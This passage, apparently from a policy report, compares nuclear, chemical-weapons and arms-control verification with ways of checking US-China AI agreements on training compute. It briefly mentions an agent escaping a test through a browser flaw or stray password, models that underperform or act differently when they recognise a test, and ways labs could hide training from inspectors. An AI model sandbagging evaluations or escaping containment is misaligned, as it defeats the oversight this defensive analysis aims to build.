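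WANO gives the report to the operator but does not publish it. Other members receive general lessons and accounts of particular events. The argument for secrecy is that staff will show a visiting engineer their bad habits if they expect advice, but not if they expect publicity or a fine. Secrecy also means that people living near the plant cannot find out what the reviewers thought of it.

Some openness may be possible without losing candour. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, runs similar reviews at governments' invitation and normally publishes the reports after 90 days unless the host country objects. But a government can choose which plant to offer, and the plant's staff have months to prepare.

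### Do the reviews make plants safer?

The best evidence comes from the United States, where INPO has gone further than WANO. It grades each plant, and at a private annual meeting chief executives see how their plants compare. The industry's insurer also uses the grades when setting premiums. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Each unplanned shutdown stresses equipment and gives operators a chance to make mistakes, even though it isn't an accident.

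INPO does not deserve all the credit for the improvement in plant safety. Federal regulators rewrote many of their rules after Three Mile Island, some of the worst plants closed, and specialist companies bought others. Every American operator joined INPO, so there is also no comparison group.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO, the industry's peer-review body, criticised the plant privately for years, but managers largely ignored it until federal regulators shut the plant down in March 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility's board a scathing letter, and senior executives soon left.

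Reviewers also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a valve had stuck in 1977, discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the federal inspectors had caught it. The main danger at Fukushima was a huge tsunami, but WANO's reviews at the time concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid little attention to whether its design could survive one.

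Severe accidents are too rare to settle the question. Commercial reactors had run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years when WANO began, and they have run for about 15,000 since. Counting only the three best-known accidents, two came before WANO (Three Mile Island and Chernobyl) and one after (Fukushima). If the risk had never changed, each accident would have had a three-in-four chance of falling in the later period. The probability that at most one of the three would do so is

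(1/4)³ + 3 × (3/4) × (1/4)² ≈ 0.16

A record this good had about a 16 percent chance of occurring through luck alone. Even a much clearer fall in accidents would not show that peer review caused it.

### Do AI labs have the same reasons to share?

Airlines and nuclear operators share safety data partly because they have a common interest in preventing accidents. AI labs have this interest too, to some extent. OpenAI's agents caused the Hugging Face break-in, but if an AI incident killed people, every lab would probably face new rules, not just the one responsible. Rivals can also gain from a lab's accident, however, because a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic or download Kimi the same day. Each government might also expect a disaster in the other country to help its own labs abroad. The common interest is probably strongest for the worst accidents and weak for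 the smaller ones, which would provide most of the lessons.

The second condition is that companies do not compete on safety. Airlines compete on fares and routes, and rarely advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. A reactor in Guangdong and one in Georgia have no customers in common. AI labs compete for the same customers around the world, and some present themselves as the safer choice. Sharing can survive competition, as it did at INPO when several American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. But INPO's habits were well established by then, whereas AI labs would have to start sharing while already competing.

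Legal protection is the condition that AI labs come closest to failing. American pilots get limited immunity, and a 1996 U.S. Senate report backed a bill to exempt voluntarily supplied aviation data from freedom of information requests. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The new state laws require AI companies to report incidents but give them no comparable immunity. A lab that voluntarily reported an incident could face a federal investigation, a lawsuit and a hostile Senate hearing. Legal protection is also the easiest condition to change, because a legislature could protect good-faith reports while still punishing deliberate wrongdoing.

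A more fundamental objection is that a safety finding about AI is often also a finding about capability. Investigators learned from the China Eastern data that someone had cut off the fuel, which would not help anyone build a better airliner. But if a lab reports that its unreleased model found an unknown flaw in a browser and used it to escape from a test, it also reveals how good the model is at hacking. A rival would learn what was possible and might guess how to achieve it, and customers might even see the warning as a reason to buy the model.

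The objection holds for many of the most important findings, but not for everything worth sharing. Suppose an agent escaped because someone had left a working password on a test machine. The lab could tell others to look for stray passwords without saying how the agent found this one or what it did next. If nobody answered the alarm for nine hours, the lab could report that too. These lessons concern the lab's procedures, and any competent lab could act on them. Sharing is much harder when a model gets past defences that everyone believed were sound, because the details needed to repair them also show what the model can do.

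Because nuclear technology has military uses, reviewers from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) study how people run power stations, not weapons work. An AI peer review could likewise examine how a lab isolates its tests, who can stop a run and whether staff respond to alarms, without access to the model weights or training code. Labs would still worry that a visiting engineer might recruit their staff or learn their research plans. American and Chinese labs could therefore begin with reviews among companies in their own country and share only the general lessons with the other country.

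## Inspecting chemical plants and nuclear laboratories without exposing secrets

Chemical companies had similar fears about inspections in the early 1990s, when governments were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. A pesticide factory can contain much the same equipment as a nerve-agent factory, so inspectors would have to enter ordinary private plants, where a temperature gauge might reveal a profitable process. Despite these fears, inspectors do enter such plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997.

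### A routine visit to a chemical plant

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and start from declarations. Each year, companies tell their government which plants make or use certain chemicals above set amounts, and the government tells the OPCW.

The treaty sorts the chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes weapons ingredients with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers bulk chemicals such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use to make plastics. Governments also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons. OPCW (2025) reports that by the end of 2024, 88 countries had declared facilities or activities for the previous year, 68 of them on time.

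The OPCW chooses which plants to visit. It gives at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days for a Schedule 3 plant. The host government already knows who might come, because the OPCW sends every member the names of proposed inspectors to accept or reject. India's National Authority for the CWC tells companies to expect a briefing of up to three hours, at which managers explain what the plant does and which areas are restricted. The inspectors can then tour the site, question staff and read records, within limits set by the treaty and any agreement for that plant.

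Inspectors can also take a sample and analyse it on site. Their instrument has a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the matches. This keeps a company's solvent secret unless it is in the library.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024. China has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other member, including the United States. According to a Chinese government text in China Daily, China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, or about 18 industrial inspections a year.

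In 2016 China declared 1,347 facilities, 26 percent of the world total, according to its own report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*. That implies about 5,200 worldwide. At 200 inspections a year, the average facility would be inspected once every 26 years, though the OPCW visits riskier plants more often and some declared plants are exempt. With inspections this infrequent, the system works more by deterring cheating than by monitoring facilities.

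China's record suggests that it does not object to foreign inspectors on principle. The OPCW's inspectors answer to an organisation that China helps to govern, and they apply the same rules in the United States as in China. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry as an incentive to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides another by barring members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members.

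### Managed access

The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. Because the site could be a missile factory, the treaty's rules for protecting secrets, called managed access, are especially detailed. The table lists five of the measures a host may use, drawn from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and how each might work at an AI lab.

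| What the host may do | Version for an AI lab | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cover sensitive equipment and remove papers | Hide the model's design and unrelated projects | The inspector may need the hidden files to understand the rest |
| Log off computers | Lock every machine outside the inspection | At a lab, the evidence is on the computers |
| Limit sample analysis to listed chemicals | Run only agreed tests and report only agreed results | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
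| Let inspectors pick a set number of buildings or rooms at random | Let them pick training runs or servers from a list | The list may be incomplete |
| Admit only one inspector to the most sensitive areas | Let one named person read a sensitive record | Nobody else can check that person's judgment |

In return, a host that covers something must make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden object is unrelated to the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The inspectors must prefer the least intrusive method that will work, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

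Random choice protects secrets surprisingly well for the amount of information it gives inspectors. Suppose a site has 50 rooms, five of them contain forbidden equipment, and inspectors may choose ten. The chance that they find at least one of the five is

1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46) ≈ 0.69

The host keeps 40 rooms closed and still runs a 69 percent risk of exposure. If only one room contains anything forbidden, the risk falls to 20 percent.

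The timetable would be much harder to copy. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country and then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits and may examine departing vehicles, but not people or personal cars.

A chemical plant can't disappear in five days, and its pipes may hold traces of what it made. But an AI model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up only one terabyte. A lab could send a copy elsewhere in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, then delete the original. An employee could also carry a copy out on a pocket-sized drive. Data centres are large and fixed, like chemical plants, so inspectors who are delayed by several days would do better to look for the machines than for the model.

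### What happens to the inspectors' notes

The convention has an annex on confidentiality, which the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site describes as legally equal to the main articles. The OPCW classifies sensitive information as restricted, protected or highly protected. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them during their employment and for five years afterwards. The director-general can discipline staff who leak information and, for a serious breach, lift their immunity so that they can be prosecuted in a national court.

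These penalties apply to the individual, and the treaty says the OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff. American law therefore lets a company seek compensation from the US government if an inspection amounts to taking its property. An AI agreement would need something similar, and the compensation could be very large. Five years of secrecy would probably be enough for most AI secrets, since few are worth much after that long, but a lab could lose its lead if a secret leaked in the first week.

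### Why nobody has called a challenge inspection

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain accused Russia of running a secret programme. It asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical the attackers had used, but did not demand access to a Russian site.

A government that requests an inspection is publicly accusing the host, which can respond by requesting one of its own. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knows where to look. If it names the wrong building, or the host has already removed the evidence, the inspectors will find nothing and the host will claim to have been cleared. Managed access adds to the problem, because a host that covers too much may leave the inspectors without a clear answer. Governments have generally preferred to raise their suspicions privately.

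Washington has also weakened the treaty's inspections. The American law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country. Beijing would expect Washington to claim similar exceptions for OpenAI or Anthropic, and would want the same for DeepSeek.

An AI agreement should therefore not depend on one government being willing to demand an inspection. Routine visits can take place without anyone making an accusation. If the inspectorate chose some sites by lottery, a government that suspected a site could wait for it to be drawn without having to explain its suspicion, though this might take a long time.

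### A box that answers yes or no

Managed access works best when the secret and the evidence are in different places, so that the host can cover the secret and still show the evidence. With a nuclear warhead, both are in the same object. If two countries agreed to dismantle warheads, an inspector would want to confirm that a sealed container held one. A radiation detector could help, but its full readings might reveal the weapon's design.

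The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object and displays only the answer to an agreed question. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996. Joint American and British research also covers them, according to Pregenzer (2011) in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*.

1. The two sides agree what counts as a yes. The container might have to hold a plutonium mass m of at least m₀, with a ratio R of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of no more than 0.1, which is typical of weapons material.
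2. They try the device on objects that are not secret, some of which should pass and some fail.
3. The host places the container beside the detector, inside an enclosure that blocks stray signals.
4. A computer in the enclosure calculates m and R from the radiation.
5. A green light comes on if m ≥ m₀ and R ≤ 0.1, and otherwise a red one. The device then erases its readings.

The host worries that the device will secretly store the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light. Whoever handles the device last could tamper with it, and the host will not let the inspector take it home after it has measured a real weapon.

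One partial remedy is to build ten identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes five of the others apart. If the host has rigged one, the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of using it and a one-in-two chance of opening it and exposing the fraud. Rigging more devices raises the risk of exposure without improving the host's odds of success. But a flaw hidden in the shared design would be in all ten, and an inspector might not recognise it. No treaty in force uses an information barrier to confirm that a container holds a warhead.

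The closest match at an AI lab is checking one number against a limit, such as whether a training run used more than an agreed amount of compute. The limit would have to stay fixed. If the inspector could change it each time, ten yes-or-no answers could narrow the true figure to one of 1,024 ranges, revealing much of the secret. A box also cannot check something that nobody knows how to calculate, such as whether a model would deceive its owner.

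*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes, fairly optimistically, that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. The preparation needed is substantial, including private and affordable ways to check hardware and an incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly if the politics changed.

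### Two explosions in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a dispute over how to verify nuclear tests by bringing two sets of instruments. They had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the dispute held up ratification. The Soviets wanted to measure the tremors from many miles away. The American method, CORRTEX, needed a cable within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), and the Soviets objected that such close access would let Americans spy.

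CORRTEX sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their echoes. If a pulse travels at speed v and returns after time t, the cable is vt/2 long. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, so the echoes return sooner and sooner. In a known type of rock, the rate at which the cable shortens shows how large the explosion was.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries tried both methods on one explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* notes that both teams brought their own monitoring equipment to each test. Soviet technicians had been working at the Nevada site since April.

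On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that the tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). But the White House was promoting the method and can't have had much time to study the data. Both countries' ratification of the treaty in 1990 is better evidence. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the measuring procedures.

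American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial by training an unimportant model in each country, measuring the compute with both sides' instruments, and comparing the readings before any agreement depended on them. But the physicists already had a treaty with an agreed limit, and an underground explosion happens at one place and time and sends seismic waves thousands of miles. A training run would be harder to measure because it may last months and a lab could divide it between buildings.

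### Los Alamos and Mianyang

The closest precedent between the United States and China is the exchange between their nuclear weapons laboratories. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, helped create the exchange. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) traces it to friendships between physicists in the 1970s.

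On one of the early visits, in 1990, five Americans toured Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Three of them had links to intelligence analysis. AFSA, the American diplomats' association, reports that what visitors learned about the rock and tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs. When Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994, the U.S. Energy Department refused.

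The formal programme began with a State Department request in July 1994. Hecker wanted broad scientific cooperation, but Washington limited the work to arms control and the security of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) stresses that both sides contributed and that no American money went to China.

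Its main project, held near Beijing in the summer of 1998, demonstrated how to guard and count nuclear material. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, the material, and instruments to measure it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that controlled entry and alarms, and software to track the stock. Both countries wanted to prevent plutonium theft, and neither had to discuss warhead design.

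Some proposals still risked exposing secrets. The Americans suggested jointly studying tremors from mining, to help monitors tell them apart from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared the data would help others work out the size of past explosions, a reasonable concern given what the visitors to Lop Nur had learned.

#### The Cox report

In 1998 a House committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. That October it widened the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese source had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons, and alleged that exchanges between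 American and Chinese laboratories had helped secrets leak.

Some of this was well founded. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a proper assessment of the value of scientific contacts. The main suspect at Los Alamos, Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

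Hecker says nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory for much of the period, so he has a reputation to defend. The dates support part of his case, since the source appeared in 1995 and the programme's workshops started in 1996. But they don't rule out spying during the informal visits of the previous 15 years.

The exchange stopped in 1999, less than a year after the demonstration. When Hecker tried to revive it in 2004, a Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial". American officials were willing to write "legal", but not "beneficial". The report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists by leading the Chinese public to believe that their achievements were stolen. Civilian institutes resumed some work and held another demonstration in 2005, but the weapons laboratories never restored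 the original programme.

#### What an AI exchange could borrow

American and Chinese labs could hold a demonstration on preventing theft, like the one in 1998, because neither country wants criminals to steal a dangerous model. They could show each other the locks, alarms and access rules protecting a server that held worthless model weights. Inventory checks, which can reveal that plutonium is missing, would not detect stolen weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

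*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation of this kind and argues that the two countries should develop checking methods that both trust. Any such project would start amid accusations of distillation, and politicians could blame it for the next leak whether or not it was responsible. The participants could protect themselves a little by keeping a joint record of every document, demonstration and visitor, signed by both sides at the time. If something leaked, an investigator could compare it with the record.

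## Checking AI training through chips, data centres and mathematical proofs

The United States and China have not agreed on a numerical limit for AI like the one physicists had to check in 1988. The two sides would have to decide what labs must promise before engineers could design an instrument to check it, and so far they don't even agree that labs should slow down.

### The letter and Beijing's answer

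In a letter of 28 July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,300 staff at the leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which could speed up progress beyond what people can follow. The signatories wanted a government to have the means to slow down if it later decided it had to.

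IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking them. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement on the subject in September. The AI clauses the two leaders published that month don't mention the pace of AI development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance on pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know whether to support a pause, partly because China might carry on.

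Beijing has been less receptive, as its Foreign Ministry's reaction to Amodei's essay showed. The Korea Times opinion article *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Xi said in July that AI must always stay under human control, but in the same remarks opposed placing one country's security above that of others.

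A limit's effect on the American lead would depend on its form. If both countries promised not to train models above a fixed size, China could keep improving until it reached that size, and the lead would shrink. If both promised to improve no faster than an agreed rate, the lead would stay roughly as it is. China should therefore find a limit on size easier to accept, while the United States should more readily accept a limit on the rate of improvement.

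Some Chinese scholars are more eager to check AI development than their government is to slow it down. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University site, Dong argues that developers should not be the only ones with records of what their models did. Dong also argues that cryptography can already prove facts to outsiders without exposing a model's weights.

### Making a promise checkable

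Nobody can check whether a lab is "pacing" itself. The lab might instead make a checkable claim, such as "Between 1 January and 30 June, this company used no chips in its declared data centres for a training run of more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP."

Even this sentence needs definitions. A lab could train a model to just under the limit, save the weights, and start a new run from them the next day, so the count has to include all of a model's training runs. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers, so the two sides would have to agree whether this counts toward the limit.

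An inspector can confirm what happened in a declared data centre, but the company would also have to show that it has no undeclared ones, which is much harder.

Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, offers three other claims that outsiders might check: that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones; that the model running on those chips passed certain tests; and that a training run is following agreed code and data. The first could matter most in a pause, because labs could keep serving customers while outsiders confirmed that nobody was training a successor. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in governments wanting such claims checked.

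Amodei prefers to tie limits to what a model can do. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* describes his proposal for checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. This is closer to what people fear, but a lab learns a model's abilities only after training it, and a model may underperform on a test it recognises. Training compute is a cruder guide to danger, but a lab can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can partly measure it from the chips' electricity use.

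### People with access

Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, divide the ways of checking such claims into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They regard the three as complementary and say some mechanisms are more mature than others.

Oversight relies on people outside the lab to check what it declares about its data centres, chips and large training runs. They read the lab's records, interview its staff, and compare the declaration with other evidence, such as chip invoices or electricity bills. For instance, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts when running continuously. If a company has declared 5,000 of them and no other machines at a site that uses 10 megawatts day and night, an inspector has reason to ask what else is using the power.

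*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that existing rules rely on developers to report on their own systems, and argues that these reports cannot replace outside checks. It also lists protection for whistleblowers, who may know about an undeclared building.

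Oversight is the most mature approach, since METR's embedded evaluators already work inside Anthropic. It also reveals the most about a lab, and overseers can still be fooled. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, and so depends largely on logs that the lab supplies.

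### Repeating part of the work

In a proof-based check, the lab has to produce evidence that would be very hard to fake. The most practical version is to repeat some of the training:

1. Before the run, the lab records hashes of its training code and data, so that it cannot swap the files later.
2. During the run, it saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records a hash of each copy.
3. After the run, the checker picks some of the intervals at random.
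4. A computer that both sides trust starts from the saved weights at the beginning of each chosen interval and repeats the training.
5. The checker compares the result with the weights the lab saved at the end.

Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals, the lab has lied about 50 of them, and the checker repeats 60. The chance of catching at least one lie is about

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The check uses about 6 percent as much compute as the original run, which is feasible but still requires a large data centre for a frontier run. If the lab lied about only one interval, the chance of catching it falls to 6 percent.

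Two honest computers also give slightly different answers, because chips round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measures the difference as

error = ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖

where w is the list of expected weights, w′ is the recalculated list, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. In its experiments the error stayed small in every configuration but grew as the repeated stretch became longer. Short stretches give a cleaner comparison, but the lab then has to stop more often to calculate hashes. The experiments covered fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, so they say less about a frontier run lasting months. The checker must also tolerate some error, and a clever lab might hide a small change inside the tolerance.

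Anyone who repeats a training run to check it needs the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that. As Lawfare explains, one party runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other the result, with evidence that the calculation was correct, without revealing the data. Such proofs work well for small calculations. For large models, producing the proof takes vastly more computing than the calculation itself, so nobody can use them on a frontier training run yet.

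Neither kind of proof shows that a lab has declared all its training runs. A lab could give an accurate account of a harmless model while training a dangerous one in another building. A proof can also show that the lab used the data file it said it would use, but not that the data were safe.

### Instruments in the data centre

Infrastructure-based checks use the equipment itself to gather evidence. One type is attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts a program, it calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash with the key. A checker then uses the manufacturer's matching public key to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

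Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support a related technique called confidential computing, which protects data while a chip works on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that such techniques can already support credible claims about computations on a limited scale, if the work is not very sensitive. For the most secret work, governments would have to invest heavily in the security of the data centre and the equipment around it. Attestation reveals little to the checker, but it is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. Someone who extracts the key from one chip can sign false statements, and the checker has to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy.

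Another type of check uses a network tap, which sits on the connections into and out of a group of servers and records a hash of everything that passes. Later, the checker asks the lab to produce some of the traffic, confirms that it matches the hash, and has a trusted computer repeat the work. If the declared model would not have produced the recorded answer to the same question, the lab was running something else.

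Limiting the speed of the cables between groups of servers can also enforce a rule directly, since it would severely slow ordinary training of a very large model but barely affect customers. In ordinary training, these groups constantly exchange updates to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The text of a conversation passes through the same connection almost instantly.

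These systems are less developed than the other two approaches. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack them. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, which is more reassuring than a demonstration by the seller. But a rack holds dozens of chips, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands or more. An undeclared cable would defeat even the best tap, so inspectors would still have to examine the building.

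War on the Rocks argues that checking is hardest when permitted and forbidden work share a site. It contrasts missile silos, which are easy to identify, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres are more like fermenters, because the same chips can run a model for customers in the afternoon and train another overnight.

### What governments could check, and when

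Harack, Trager and colleagues are among the more optimistic researchers in the field. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judged several kinds of agreement by whether each side could verify the other's compliance.

| Agreement | If governments signed it today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Checkable, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
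| Pool resources for an international project | Checkable | Checkable |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | Not checkable | Perhaps |
| Regulate what data centres compute | Not checkable | Checkable |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Under their scheme for data centres, each country installs simple, single-purpose checking devices in its own centres. The countries also create a separate centre that both have inspected, where computers can repeat parts of the work without revealing it to either government.

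Harack and colleagues deliberately chose difficult assumptions. They assumed that labs can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions. But their forecast depends heavily on "serious effort". Much of the equipment does not exist yet, and neither government has committed to building it. Research is under way, though, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

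### A draft agreement to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) show what a complete treaty might look like in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. The treaty would aim to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, and a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it.

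The draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using current AI systems. Members would find existing chips through company declarations, supply records, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They would track new chips from the factory and move chips into monitored sites, where inspectors would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

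The ceiling is very low. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used nearly six times as much compute to train Kimi K2.5, and that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows what scale is dangerous. Other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Serious proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, which shows that the science doesn't settle where the limit should be.

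Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and some useful AI, could expose secrets during inspections, and could give authoritarian governments new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower will probably find the agreement terrible, and better chip monitoring would not settle that disagreement.

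A more practical objection is that the draft would require too much at once. The opinion article in The Korea Times argues against any sweeping deal and favours letting each side see what the other fears and how it is addressing those fears. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they offer a version that governments could introduce in stages.

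### How long a secret run would take

An H100 can deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second in training. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a run of C FLOP on N such chips takes

days = C / (N × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP comes to about 29,000 chip-days. The table applies the formula to three sizes of run, ignoring breakdowns and the difficulty of coordinating many chips.

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Kimi K2.5 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
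|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 29 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 168 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 17 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2 days | 145 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the draft would start monitoring groups of chips at the equivalent of 16 H100s. The 16-chip row explains this threshold, since a group that size would need about five years to reach the ceiling, long enough for a new algorithm or an informer to change the situation. The rule would also bring small university clusters under international monitoring, which would be expensive and unpopular.

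A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips could pass the draft's limit in a month. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cheat would need about 100,000 chips to pass it within half a year, and would have to hide a huge building and its power supply. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits much more capable models.

### Finding the buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a data centre must be for outsiders to be unable to detect it. The best clue in a satellite image is the cooling equipment.

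| H100s or equivalent | Power | What is visible from above | Data centres of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers, which are rare on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

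In one open study, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But no one in the study was trying to hide a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment could defeat detection even at 10,000 chips or more. The 1,000-chip site that could break the draft's limit in a month is much too small for satellites to detect reliably.

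Counting chips may work better than looking for buildings. Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, and researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If a cheating party gathered 1 percent of that million in one place, and the chips performed like H100s, it could repeat the Kimi K2.5 training run in 17 days.

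New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could register each chip as it left and check later that it had arrived at a monitored site. China is trying to build its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to visit Chinese factories too.

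*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws lessons from how nuclear inspectors combine accounts of declared material with cameras, site visits, satellite images and environmental samples. Environmental sampling has no good equivalent for chips. A dust sample can reveal uranium work long after it has stopped, but computers leave no similar residue that shows which model they trained.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

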